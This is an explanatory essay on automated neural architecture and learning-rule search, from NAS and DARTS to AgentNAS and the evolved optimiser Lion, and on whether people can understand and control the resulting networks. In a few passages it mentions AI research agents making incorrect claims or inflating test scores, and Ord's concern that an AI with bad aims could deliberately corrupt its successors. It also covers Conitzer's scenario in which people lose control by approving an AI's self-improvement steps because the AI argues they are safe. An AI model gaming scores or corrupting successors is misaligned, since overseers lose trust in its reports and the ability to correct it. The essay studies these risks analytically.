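# AI systems that design AI architectures, and whether people can understand and control the results

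## What it means for a network to have no human designer

Most of the AI systems that became widely known in the 2020s are neural networks, which are programs that turn one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. The plan of those layers is the network's architecture, and people have usually designed it. By about 1990 researchers were experimenting with programs that try many architectures and keep the best, and in the second half of the 2010s they began using the method on a large scale. Since 2025 they have also used language models, the networks behind chatbots, to build agents that propose new architectures, write the code, train the resulting networks and compare them. If such systems improve, people may rely on networks whose architecture no person designed. Whether anyone could understand or control those networks depends on what a human designer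 contributes, which can be seen even in a very small network.

### A network that reads digits

A common exercise for beginners, and the subject of a tutorial from NumPy, the numerical library for the Python language, is a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. The network has three layers of units, or neurons, each of which holds one number. The input layer has 784 neurons, one for the brightness of each pixel. The output layer has ten, one for each digit, and the number in each, as 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* explains, expresses how far the network takes the picture to be that digit. Between them lies a "hidden" layer of, say, 30 neurons. Each hidden neuron multiplies every brightness $x_i$ by a number of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve $\sigma$:

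$$h_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

The output neurons do the same with the 30 hidden values. The network's 23,860 multipliers and constants are its weights. The architecture is everything in this description that doesn't depend on the weights' values: how many layers there are, how many neurons each layer has, what connects to what, and which curve the neurons use.

The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training improves them. The tutorial supplies 60,000 pictures with the right answer attached. For a batch of these, a program computes the error $L$, works out how $L$ would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the error:

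$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

This procedure, gradient descent, is the learning rule. After many rounds, the programmer measures how often the network is right on 10,000 pictures not used in training.

A person wrote this network's architecture and learning rule, chose the data, and set the objective of making $L$ small. Nobody chose the values of the 23,860 weights, which do the recognising. If one hidden neuron has come to respond to a loop in the upper half of the picture, no one decided that it should. Every trained network therefore already has a part that no person designed.

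The division is the same in large models. The technical report *ZGCM-1* (2026) takes a couple of paragraphs to describe the architecture of a language model that a team at Zhongguancun Academy trained from scratch. The model has 32 layers. In each, an operation called attention lets the model draw on earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) as it processes the current one. Attention reaches back only 128 tokens in 27 of the layers, and over the whole text in the other five, at positions 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. With a few more numbers of this kind, an engineer could rebuild the untrained model. The team then ran the learning rule over more than four trillion tokens to set the model's weights, of which there are about 7.39 billion.

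### Specification, rationale, workings

A network with no human designer still has a written specification, because a computer has to run it. The specification is the code or text that fixes the architecture and the training procedure. One way to understand the network is to check this specification line by line.

Even human designers often lack a full design rationale, meaning a correct account of why the design works. The Zhongguancun team could explain why its model saved memory, but had to find out by trial whether it would still predict text as well. A language model has to store a record of earlier tokens for every layer that uses them, so cutting the layers with full attention from 32 to five cuts the memory that each token of a long text takes up in the same proportion, from 128 kibibytes to 20. This can be worked out on paper. To test prediction, the team trained six arrangements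 on 10 billion tokens each. The one with five short-range layers to every long-range layer, a ratio that Google's Gemma 3 had already used, ran fastest and ended with the same error as full attention throughout (1.93). A three-to-one ratio had very slightly lower error (1.92) but ran slower. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) calls the history of deep learning largely one of "human-driven trial and error", and the choice of ratio fits that description.

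The workings of the trained network are what its weights compute, that is, which patterns the hidden neurons detect and how the network combines them into an answer. Interpretability is the study of these workings. Neither the specification nor the rationale explains them, so someone who knows exactly why five long-range layers are enough still does not know how the finished model solves a geometry problem.

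*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an essay by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), presented the opinions of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In a 2019 comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, wrote that understanding a particular trained model is very valuable for safety, whereas understanding why an architecture or learning algorithm works well mostly helps people build more capable systems. He said automated architecture search bears on the second kind of understanding. He also expected researchers who knew why their designs worked to outcompete those who left the choice to a search.

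Olah replied that many people expect knowledge of how a network works to inform the rationale for its design. An ordinary experiment gives the researcher only one or two bits, whether the error went up or down, while looking inside the network can show where to change it. The image classifier InceptionV1, for example, has a cluster of neurons for three-dimensional curvature, so adding neurons there might help the model handle curvature better. He acknowledged that this approach had yielded little, and that while his team was studying the model, other people had added layers more or less at random and got much better results. Elsewhere in the discussion he called architecture search and the prevailing trial-and-error methods "formidable competitors" to principled design.

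If Byrnes is right, an architecture that nobody can justify adds little risk, provided that the tools for examining trained networks still work on it. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, gave reasons to doubt this. He argued that in almost every branch of engineering, people get things that do what they want by understanding the parts and combining them deliberately, while things thrown together at random either fail or have side effects. According to evhub, Olah worried that people would get used to building without this understanding, like bridge builders who have only seen wood piled up and may not notice that a structural analysis is missing when they start on a bigger bridge.

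### What control requires

Controlling an AI system means being able to predict what it will do, correct it when it goes wrong, and stop it. These abilities require different amounts of understanding. People can switch off the digit classifier without knowing anything about its weights. A programmer can also correct it with little understanding of how it works. If it confuses 4 with 9, the programmer can add more pictures of both, train it again, and test whether something else broke. Prediction requires the most understanding. The 10,000 test pictures support a good forecast of the error rate on similar pictures, but not of how the network will respond to a photograph of a shoe, for which it will still put out ten numbers. When a system acts on its own over long periods, correcting and stopping it also depend on prediction, because people have to know when to step in.

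A formal power to step in is not enough either. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines an AI that does all the work of building its successor while people approve each step. They may eventually find the process hard to follow but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them with a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and asks whether the judge will ever go against the label. The comparison relies on plausibility rather than data, but it describes how people could lose control without any safeguard visibly failing.

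### How much of the design a person writes

At one end, a person chooses every part, as in the digit classifier. The Zhongguancun model is close to this end, even though its makers used AI agents throughout. Nine core contributors rated the agents' autonomy in each kind of work on a five-level scale. In architecture design, people determine the structure at level 1 and AI helps with code. At level 2, AI fills in established templates and runs variants that people have defined. At level 3, it proposes its own variants but needs approval for major changes. At level 4, it searches autonomously within goals that people set, and at level 5 it also chooses the research directions. Six contributors put architecture design at level 2, two at level 1 and one at level 3, while seven chose level 4 for running and monitoring experiments. By these ratings, AI had taken over most of the labour around the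 design, but people still did most of the designing. The ratings are the builders' own impressions of one project, and *ZGCM-1* cautions that they measure autonomy, not quality.

In neural architecture search, a person defines the search space, which is the set of designs the program may consider, and a fitness score to rank them, but leaves the choice of the final design to the program. For the digit classifier, the space might be "one to five hidden layers, each with 10 to 500 neurons" and the score might be accuracy on pictures held back from training. This space contains more than 28 trillion networks. Anyone who reads its description knows the general structure of every one, even though nobody has looked at more than a handful.

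That assurance weakens once a machine writes the search space. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs both a starting architecture and the space around it, which a conventional search algorithm then explores. Other systems have no search space, so no list of permitted parts limits what they try. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) contrasts earlier methods, which work within "constrained, predefined spaces", with research agents that express ideas in ordinary language and test them by running code. A minimal example is autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, runs it for five minutes, checks the error on held-out text, and keeps or reverts the edit. A person writes a page of instructions and, according to Karpathy's announcement, reproduced by Garry's List, "iterates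 on the prompt" while the agent iterates on the code. People also wrote the roughly 630 lines of code that the agent starts with.

A person contributes least to a network's design when they write only the request. Conitzer tried this as an ordinary user, asking an AI system to train from scratch the largest language model its environment allowed, without giving any real detail on how to do it. The system produced a small working model. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated a range of them, apparently with some success. The model was poor, which he attributes mainly to its small scale. He thinks the exercise shows that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but not that it can find radically new ideas.

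His caveat shows that the phrase "no human designer" is ambiguous. An AI system can write every line of a specification and still reproduce a design it learned from published papers. In that case, many people understand networks like this one, even though no person wrote it. Understanding becomes a problem when the design itself is also new, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

### Good's argument and the chain of claims

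The request can itself come from a machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines", leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, he wrote, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

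Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this repetition explicitly, with one AI creating a second, which creates a third, and so on. He uses the usual name for this, recursive self-improvement, whether people do almost all of the work, some of it or none, and even when the gains soon fizzle out. Although Good's conclusion depends on large gains at each step, the worry about understanding does not, since many modest improvements could also add up to designs that people can't follow.

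That worry is appealing partly because of a comparison with evolution, a blind search that produced human beings. The following claims restate the worry in a form that evidence can support or weaken.

1. **AI systems can produce architectures or learning rules that are new and good enough for developers to adopt.** Researchers are certainly trying. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes teams of agents at work on a cheaper form of attention, and warns that agents may make incorrect claims, overlook earlier work, or raise test scores without improving broader capabilities. A record of rediscoveries and inflated scores would count against the claim.

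2. **People will lack a correct rationale for these designs.** The fair comparison is with human designs, whose rationale is often a table of trial results. The claim fails if people can work out afterwards why the winning designs win, or if agents supply explanations that hold up under test.

3. **The networks trained from these designs will be harder to examine than today's.** Today's weights have no author either, so a new architecture adds to the problem only if it defeats methods that work on current networks. On Byrnes's view most of the danger hangs on this claim.

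4. **The loss of understanding will reduce control.** People predict, correct and stop many things that they understand poorly, and testing may go a long way. The claim needs cases in which a system behaves in ways that its tests gave no sign of, and in which knowledge of its design or workings would have given warning.

5. **Repetition will make the gap wider.** Each successor may be harder to follow than the system that designed it, while people keep approving the steps. Ord adds two reasons for concern that do not depend on obscure designs: capabilities may advance faster than safety research, and a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt every system after it. Against the claim stands the possibility that AI systems also get better at explaining designs to people, and that developers refuse to adopt what they cannot follow.

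## How neural architecture search works

Neural architecture search has the longest record of any method for automating network design, so it is a good first test of whether machines can produce new architectures that developers would adopt. A search has three parts: a search space, a search strategy (the rule for choosing what to try next), and a performance estimate (the procedure for giving each candidate a fitness score). In the searches that made the field well known, between 2016 and 2019, people wrote all three parts, and researchers later measured how much difference the program's choice among the designs made.

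### Spaces and scores

Most early searches were for networks that classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. These networks rely on convolution, in which a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the picture and the network computes the same weighted sum at every position. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) let their program set the height of the filters in each layer (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), their width (the same options) and their number (24, 36, 48 or 64). That gives 64 possible settings for one layer and $64^{15}$, or about $10^{27}$, for fifteen layers. The program also chooses which earlier layers feed into which later ones, which increases the number of possible networks further.

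The obvious way to estimate a candidate's performance is to train it fully, but this is slow. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) reports a training time of four hours for a CIFAR-10 network on one GPU, the kind of chip developers usually use to train networks. Stopping unpromising candidates early cut the average to 19 minutes. Letting all candidates share one set of weights, so that none needs separate training, cut it to less than a minute. These faster estimates are less reliable. When Li and Talwalkar retrained four designs that a search had produced, the one with the lowest error after 100 epochs (passes through the training data) had the highest error after 600.

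### A network that writes designs

Zoph and Le's search strategy is a neural network, which they call the controller. It is recurrent, meaning that it produces a sequence one item at a time, using its earlier outputs. It first gives a probability for each possible filter height in a layer. The program draws a height according to these probabilities and feeds it back to the controller, which then gives probabilities for the width, and so on until the design is complete. The program builds that network, trains it for 50 epochs on 45,000 pictures and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward $R$ is the cube of this accuracy.

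Gradient descent can't improve the controller in the usual way, because no formula says how $R$ would change if the controller's weights changed slightly. Between the two lie a series of discrete choices and a whole training run. Zoph and Le therefore used REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and not from correct answers. For a batch of $m$ designs, each consisting of $T$ choices $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the rule moves the controller's weights $\theta$ in the direction

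$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P\big(a^{(k)}_t \mid a^{(k)}_{t-1},\dots,a^{(k)}_1;\theta\big)\,(R_k-b)$$

where $b$ is a running average of earlier results. Suppose $b$ is 0.80. A design with 95% accuracy earns $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$, so $R-b$ is positive and the update makes every choice in that design more likely. A design with 90% accuracy earns 0.73, and its choices become less likely. This is a crude way to assign credit, since a poor filter size in an otherwise good network gains probability along with everything else. Only a large number of samples averages such accidents out.

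That is one reason the method needed so much computing power. The CIFAR-10 search trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs and tried 12,800 designs in total. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, the work took two weeks, attracted a lot of press and started the modern revival of the subject.

The first famous machine-designed network roughly equalled the best human-designed ones, but it also needed some human help. Zoph and Le let the controller include pooling layers, which shrink the picture, at two positions they had fixed, and it produced a 39-layer network with a test error of 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error to 3.65%, their best result. The best hand-designed network in their comparison had an error of 3.46%, though it used a parameter-saving technique that theirs did not.

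### Evolving a cell

The number of possible networks grows exponentially with depth and width, as *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) points out. Many later searches therefore looked for a small module, or cell, and stacked copies of it to build the network. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) took this approach. Its networks use two types of cell, normal and reduction, and the image shrinks after each reduction cell. Each cell has five steps, and each step takes two earlier results, applies an operation to each and adds the outcomes. The operations come from a fixed list of eight, mostly convolutions and pooling.

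The search strategy imitates breeding:

1. Train 100 random designs. These are the starting population.
2. Draw 25 of them at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent with one random change, which either reconnects an input inside a cell or swaps one operation for another. (In 5% of cases, the copy is exact.)
4. Train the child, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.
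5. Remove the oldest member, however accurate it is.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the program has trained 20,000 networks. Earlier algorithms removed the worst of the sample instead of the oldest member, so a design that scored well in one lucky training run could keep being chosen as a parent indefinitely. When the oldest member is removed, a design persists only through its descendants, which must score well in their own training runs. Real and colleagues found that this made the search explore a wider range of designs before it settled.

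Real and colleagues ran evolution, a controller like Zoph and Le's, and plain random search five times each, with the same search space and training code. Each run used 450 GPUs for about a week. Evolution was ahead at first. After 20,000 networks, evolution and the controller were about equally accurate, and both were ahead of random search, but the evolved networks needed less computation to run. Real and colleagues then enlarged one evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It reached 83.9% accuracy, a record at the time. They describe it as the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand-made ones.

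### Search by gradient descent

Both methods treat the training of a candidate as a black box that returns a number. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, found a way to apply gradient descent to the architecture itself. In an ordinary cell, each connection carries one operation. In DARTS, during the search, it carries all of them at once, in a weighted blend:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

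Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the list of candidate operations, and each operation $o$ has an adjustable number $\alpha_o$. All the $\alpha$ values start at zero, so with eight candidates each contributes one eighth of the blend. Raising one value slightly shifts the blend towards that operation. The effect on the network's error can be calculated, so gradient descent can adjust the $\alpha$ values to reduce it.

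The search then has two sets of numbers to find, the architecture $\alpha$ and the weights $w$, and one problem sits inside the other:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{val}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w} L_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

The program should find the architecture that has the lowest error on held-back pictures after its weights have been trained on the training pictures. It is important to use separate pictures for choosing the architecture and training the weights. When Liu and colleagues fitted the architecture ($\alpha$) and the weights ($w$) together on all the data, they got test errors of 3.56% and 4.16% with two different procedures, while picking the best of 24 random cells gave 3.29%. They attribute the higher errors to the architecture overfitting the data, much as weights can.

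Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a network to completion for every small change in $\alpha$. DARTS replaces this with a single look-ahead step of size $\xi$:

$$w^*(\alpha)\approx w-\xi\,\nabla_w L_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

The program alternates between one update of $\alpha$ and one of $w$. Liu and colleagues illustrate why the look-ahead helps with a toy problem in which $\alpha$ and $w$ are single numbers, $L_{train}=(w-\alpha)^2$ and $L_{val}=\alpha w-2\alpha+1$. Training moves $w$ to the value of $\alpha$, so the validation loss after training is $\alpha^2-2\alpha+1=(\alpha-1)^2$, and the best choice is $\alpha=1$. A program that treats $w$ as fixed while it adjusts $\alpha$ uses the slope $w-2$ and settles at $\alpha=w=2$, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. With a look-ahead step of $\xi=0.5$, it reaches $\alpha=1$. On CIFAR-10, the cell found without the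 look-ahead had 3.00% error, and the cell found with it had 2.76%.

At the end, the program turns the blend back into a definite design. Each node keeps its two strongest incoming operations and drops the rest. The program then discards the weights from the search, stacks 20 cells into a larger network and trains that from scratch. Liu and colleagues ran the search four times, which took four GPU-days in total, and kept the best cell. Evolutionary search had taken 3,150 GPU-days. The conversion is a weak point, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because the program optimised the blend rather than the final cell.

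### A billion cells from seven operations

The DARTS space became a standard testing ground, and it is small enough to count. A cell has two inputs and four internal nodes, and each node takes exactly two of the results that precede it. The first node has only the two inputs to choose from, so there is one possible pair. The next can also use the first node's output, which makes three pairs, and the remaining nodes have six and ten. That gives

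$$1\times3\times6\times10=180$$

wiring patterns. Each of a node's two connections carries one of seven operations, so a node has $7^2=49$ possible assignments and four nodes have $49^4=5{,}764{,}801$. The number of cells is

$$180\times49^4\approx1.04\times10^9$$

A network needs a normal cell and a reduction cell, and there are about $10^{18}$ possible pairs, though some are the same graph with its nodes in a different order. Training one pair every second since the Big Bang would have covered a little under half of them.

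All of this variety comes from seven operations that people wrote: two sizes of separable convolution (a form of convolution that needs less computation), two sizes of dilated separable convolution (whose filters have gaps to cover a wider area), two kinds of pooling, and an identity operation that leaves its input unchanged. The eighth candidate in the blend, "zero", stands for no connection, and the program excludes it from the finished cell. People also decided that every node has two inputs, that each separable convolution runs twice, that the reduction cells sit one third and two thirds of the way up the stack, and how many cells there are. An engineer who knows these rules can immediately read any of the $10^{18}$ designs, but may not know why the program chose that design over another.

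### Searched designs against random ones

In 2019 two groups examined how much better the cell chosen by a search is than a random one. Earlier papers had made similar comparisons, but these were often weak. Liu and colleagues tried 24 random designs for CIFAR-10, and the ENAS paper, which introduced a search method that shares weights between candidates, tried one.

Li and Talwalkar gave random search a budget closer to that of its rivals. In one version, the program starts many random designs, trains each for a single epoch, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and so on. In the other, all designs share one set of weights. The program picks a random design for each small batch of pictures and trains only the weights that this design uses, then scores thousands of random designs with the result and keeps the best. Neither version learns anything about which designs to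 propose. Their CIFAR-10 results, all from the DARTS space, were:

| Method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Mean test error |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 24 random designs, from Liu and colleagues | 4 | 3.29% ± 0.15 |
| Random search with early stopping, over 700 designs | 9 | 3.03% ± 0.13 |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% ± 0.08 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% ± 0.12 |

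Random search with shared weights slightly outperformed DARTS at predicting text from the Penn Treebank collection. It reached a perplexity of 55.5, compared with 55.7 in the DARTS paper. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A hand-designed model had already reached 54.4.

Li and Talwalkar had tuned their method's settings, and its best results were partly luck. Five more CIFAR-10 runs brought its average error to 2.92%, and a second run on the language task scored 56.5. Most of the competing methods had reported only a single run, so their results call for the same caution. Li and Talwalkar also found 12 papers introducing new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

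Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, set a lower bar. They compared searched designs with the average random design, so that a method got credit for anything better than a blind draw. They took eight search methods and five image collections. For each combination they ran the search eight times, drew eight random designs from the same space, trained all 16 in the same way, and computed the relative improvement

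$$RI=100\times\frac{Acc_m-Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

where $Acc_m$ is the mean accuracy of the searched designs and $Acc_r$ that of the random ones. In 13 of the 40 comparisons the searched designs did worse than the random ones. They were more than 1% better in only seven. DARTS ranged from −0.13% to 0.32%, and just one method, PDARTS, came out ahead on all five collections.

Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. The worst reached 96.18% accuracy and the best 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS cell, at 97.24%, lies within one standard deviation of that mean. Differences this small are hard to tell from noise. When the group trained 32 designs twice, changing only the random starting point, the two runs ranked about three quarters of the pairs in the same order; chance would give half. The training procedure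 made far more difference than the design. A full set of refinements, such as masking out patches of the images and training for longer, raised accuracy by more than three percentage points. The choice of operations also had little effect. When the group swapped in a deliberately clumsy list, with plain convolutions up to 11 pixels wide, accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the networks very likely performed well because of the cell structure, which people had engineered.

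Calling networks of this generation "designed by a machine" therefore overstates the machine's role. A cell picked at random from the DARTS search space would have performed nearly as well as one found by the search, so most of the credit belongs to the people who built the search space and the training procedure. The missing rationale also matters less than it seems to, because there is often little to explain about why the winning cell beat similar ones.

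Search still helps in some cases. Real and colleagues found that both evolution and the controller beat random search, and Zoph and Le found that their controller beat it when designing recurrent cells for text. Search can contribute more where designs differ more in quality, but by 2019 researchers had refined the image-cell spaces until hardly any design in them was bad.

### Searches over language models

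The networks in those earlier experiments were tiny by current standards. In 2025 and 2026, developers have used architecture search mainly to make language models cheaper to run. Many recent models are hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers and use operations that need less memory in the rest. Choosing the operation for each layer is the kind of combinatorial problem that suits a search.

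Liquid AI used neural architecture search to design a family of models for phones and laptops. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for the best quality within tight limits on response time and peak memory, with candidates tested on the target hardware. The resulting design is simpler than many hand-made hybrids. Most layers use gated short convolutions, which combine each token with a few neighbours, and a small minority use an efficient form of attention. The search did not select state-space or linear-attention layers, two popular substitutes for full attention. Liquid AI released four standard models with this design, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters, and a variant with 8.3 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are active at a time.

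NVIDIA has applied search to several models, including Jet-Nemotron (2025), whose makers call their method "post neural architecture search". *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that a hybrid found by search had a perplexity at least 0.74 lower than that of every comparison model with 500 million parameters. The company has also used search to shrink a finished model. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes cutting a model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion. An architecture router determines which parts of the model to mask, and gradient descent trains the router on two losses, one for departing from a larger model's outputs and one for missing the target size. The router descends from the $\alpha$ values in DARTS but works at a vastly greater scale. The compute needed for search has also kept falling. *DASH* (2026) presents a differentiable search over hybrid attention that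 takes minutes on a single GPU.

Developers have released these models, so machine search does produce designs good enough to adopt. It is less clear how new the designs are, because the LFM2 search produced a simple arrangement of known parts, and the router can only remove parts from an existing model.

### When a language model writes the space

If the results depend mostly on the search space, automating the design of that space matters more than automating the search within it. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* automated the design of the space in July 2026 with a system called AgentNAS. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first proposes up to eight complete architectures at a time, with training settings. The system briefly trains each candidate, up to 160 in total, and returns the scores to the model. The model then divides the best design, called the seed, into up to 20 slots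 and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each. A space with 20 slots and eight options per slot has $8^{20}$ designs, or about $10^{18}$, roughly the size of the DARTS space. Finally, a conventional algorithm, by default the ageing evolution of Real and colleagues, tests up to 160 combinations of modules.

On 17 varied tasks, such as classifying heart recordings and predicting the results of chess games, AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11. The language model's seeds alone beat it on 10. When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times on six of the tasks, the evolutionary stage improved results by a statistically significant amount on three. On the chess task, for example, it lowered the mean error from 36.59% to 34.59%.

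Within the spaces that the language model wrote, random search again did about as well as evolution, and each won on three of the six tasks. The choice of space made a large difference. On CIFARTile, a task whose images each consist of four CIFAR-10 photographs, random search in the language model's space had an error of 11.28% after 160 trials. In einspace, a far wider space that people had defined with a grammar of basic operations, its error was 69.10% after 1,000 trials. Guessing among the four classes would give about 75%. The best einspace result, 37.24%, came from evolution that started with existing hand-designed networks. A very wide space allows stranger designs, but most of them are bad, and a search that starts from scratch struggles to find the good ones.

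Training settings, whose importance Yang and colleagues had stressed, mattered here too. On a task with pictures projected onto a sphere, the AgentNAS design had an error of 38.71% with its own settings and 58.83% with those used for einspace. Einspace's error was 66.37%, so the architecture accounts for part of the advantage and the settings for much of the rest.

In AgentNAS, a machine took over writing the list of parts, the job that contributed most to the results in the 2019 experiments. People still chose the tasks and scores and wrote the prompts. An engineer could still read the designs, because the list exists as code before the search begins and its contents are mostly familiar. The modules that the search added to its seeds include published gates, normalisation layers and forms of attention, which the language model knows from the research literature. The evidence is limited to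 small and medium-sized tasks, with every candidate trained on a single GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory.

The list still limits what a search can find. For a fluid-flow problem, three language models each proposed the same type of network as a seed, and the search improved only one of the three. In the space that Sonnet wrote, every alternative for the crucial layers kept the seed's way of mixing channels, so the search could not change it. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a space that included a lighter alternative, and the search selected it. ASI-Arch, a 2025 system, uses no such list because its agents write new architectures directly as code.

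## Searches that discover the learning rule itself

In every search described so far, a program chose the architecture, and then gradient descent, a learning rule that people had written, trained the network. Researchers have also searched for learning rules, which leaves less of the system for people to design. An architecture limits what a network can compute, and for any given training data, the learning rule determines which of those computations the network ends up performing. If different rules trained two copies of the digit classifier on the same 60,000 pictures, the copies would end up with different values for their 23,860 weights. Developers can also apply one rule to networks of many shapes, and to data collected after the search ended.

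In a search for a learning rule, an inner loop trains a network with a candidate rule, and an outer loop scores the trained network and changes the rule, much as natural selection shapes how animals learn. The resulting rule may be a short program or a neural network, and people can understand the program far more easily.

### Learning algorithms from high-school mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to keep as much human knowledge as possible out of the search. Each candidate is a program with three functions that share a small memory. Setup runs once and fills in starting values. Predict reads an example and writes an answer. Learn then receives the correct answer and may change anything in the memory. The programs are built from 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. These operations don't include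 derivatives, so a program could use gradient descent only if the search assembled it from simpler parts.

All three functions start empty. The search uses ageing evolution, which Real's group had earlier used on image cells. Each random change to a copied program inserts or deletes an instruction, alters one of an instruction's inputs or outputs, or rewrites a whole function. The tasks are tiny, so one processor core can test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

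AutoML-Zero needs that speed because good programs are very rare. Random search found only one acceptable program in ten million, even when the task was to fit a simple linear relation and the space was deliberately restricted. Evolution was about five times as efficient, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. The search therefore contributes much more to the results in AutoML-Zero than in the DARTS space, where a random cell was nearly as good as a searched one.

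In one experiment, the right answers came from a small two-layer "teacher" network, and the programs could use only the operations that such a network needs. With a single task, evolution produced a program that copied the teacher's formula and stored its weights as constants, which involves no learning at all. With 100 tasks, each with different weights, no fixed set of constants would do. Evolution then produced a Learn function that works out the error and sends it back through the layers, which is backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients. If $x$ is the input, $M$ and $v$ are the weights of the two layers, and $\delta$ is the correct answer minus the prediction, the evolved code computes

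$$M \leftarrow M+\eta\,\delta\,\big(v\circ H(Mx)\big)x^{\top},\qquad v\leftarrow v+\eta\,\delta\,H(Mx)$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $H$ is 1 for each active hidden neuron and 0 for the others. The first update is the exact gradient step, and the second is an approximation because it uses whether each hidden neuron was active but not how strongly. Anyone who knows the correct formula can spot the difference in the code.

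The team then ran searches with a much longer list of operations, on tasks such as telling two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures apart. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy on full-size pictures, compared with 82.22% for the network. It adds noise to its inputs, multiplies them together in pairs, and scales every gradient to the same length, all techniques that researchers had already used. It was much less accurate than the best image classifiers of the time because the search space could not express convolution.

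Real and colleagues had every line of this program but still had to work to understand it. One puzzling piece of code swaps the weights at the end of Predict and swaps them back at the start of Learn. The two functions alternate during training, so the swap has no effect. Only Predict runs during testing, so the program then makes its predictions with the sum of all the weights it held during training, which is similar to a known technique called weight averaging. To find out which pieces mattered, the team automatically removed redundant instructions and looked for fragments that recurred in separate runs. They then tested those fragments by deleting them and by inserting them into simpler programs.

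This usually gave the team a rationale. When training had to be quick, all 30 runs evolved a step size that shrinks over time, a well-known remedy, while only three of 30 control runs did. But when the task had ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the step size from the average of the weights, which none of the control runs did. The team could not say why, even though the code was completely legible.

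### Lion and the people who simplified it

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, narrowed the search to the optimiser, the part of a learning rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. They started from AdamW, the optimiser most developers were using. For each weight, it stores a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The search could combine 45 mathematical functions in programs of any length. A random search of more than two million programs found nothing close to AdamW, but an evolutionary search improved on it.

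The main difficulty was scale. Each test took at most 20 minutes on one chip, but people wanted to use the optimiser in training runs that could be over 10,000 times larger. Some programs kept improving on the small tests while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. The team therefore tried promising programs on tasks ten times and then a hundred times larger, and kept those that still beat the baseline. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days.

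By the end of a typical search, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect on its output, and software could delete them. In the program that the team selected, the core of what remained was

$$m=0.101\,g+0.899\,v,\qquad v\leftarrow -0.109\,g+1.109\,m,\qquad \text{update}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}}$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $v$ is a stored number. The program also clipped the gradient and took its arcsine beforehand, and it calculated a hyperbolic cosine at the end.

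People did the remaining simplification. The cosine could go because the program overwrote the result before using it. Dividing $m$ by $\sqrt{m^2}$ leaves only its sign, +1 or −1. If the constants are rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, substituting the first equation into the second gives $v\leftarrow0.01\,g+0.99\,v$, an ordinary running average. (The unrounded constants give 0.997 instead of 0.99, which is an average that reaches about three times as far back, so the rounding altered the rule a little.) The clipping and the arcsine did affect the output, but Chen and colleagues saw no loss of quality without them and took them out. They called the result Lion:

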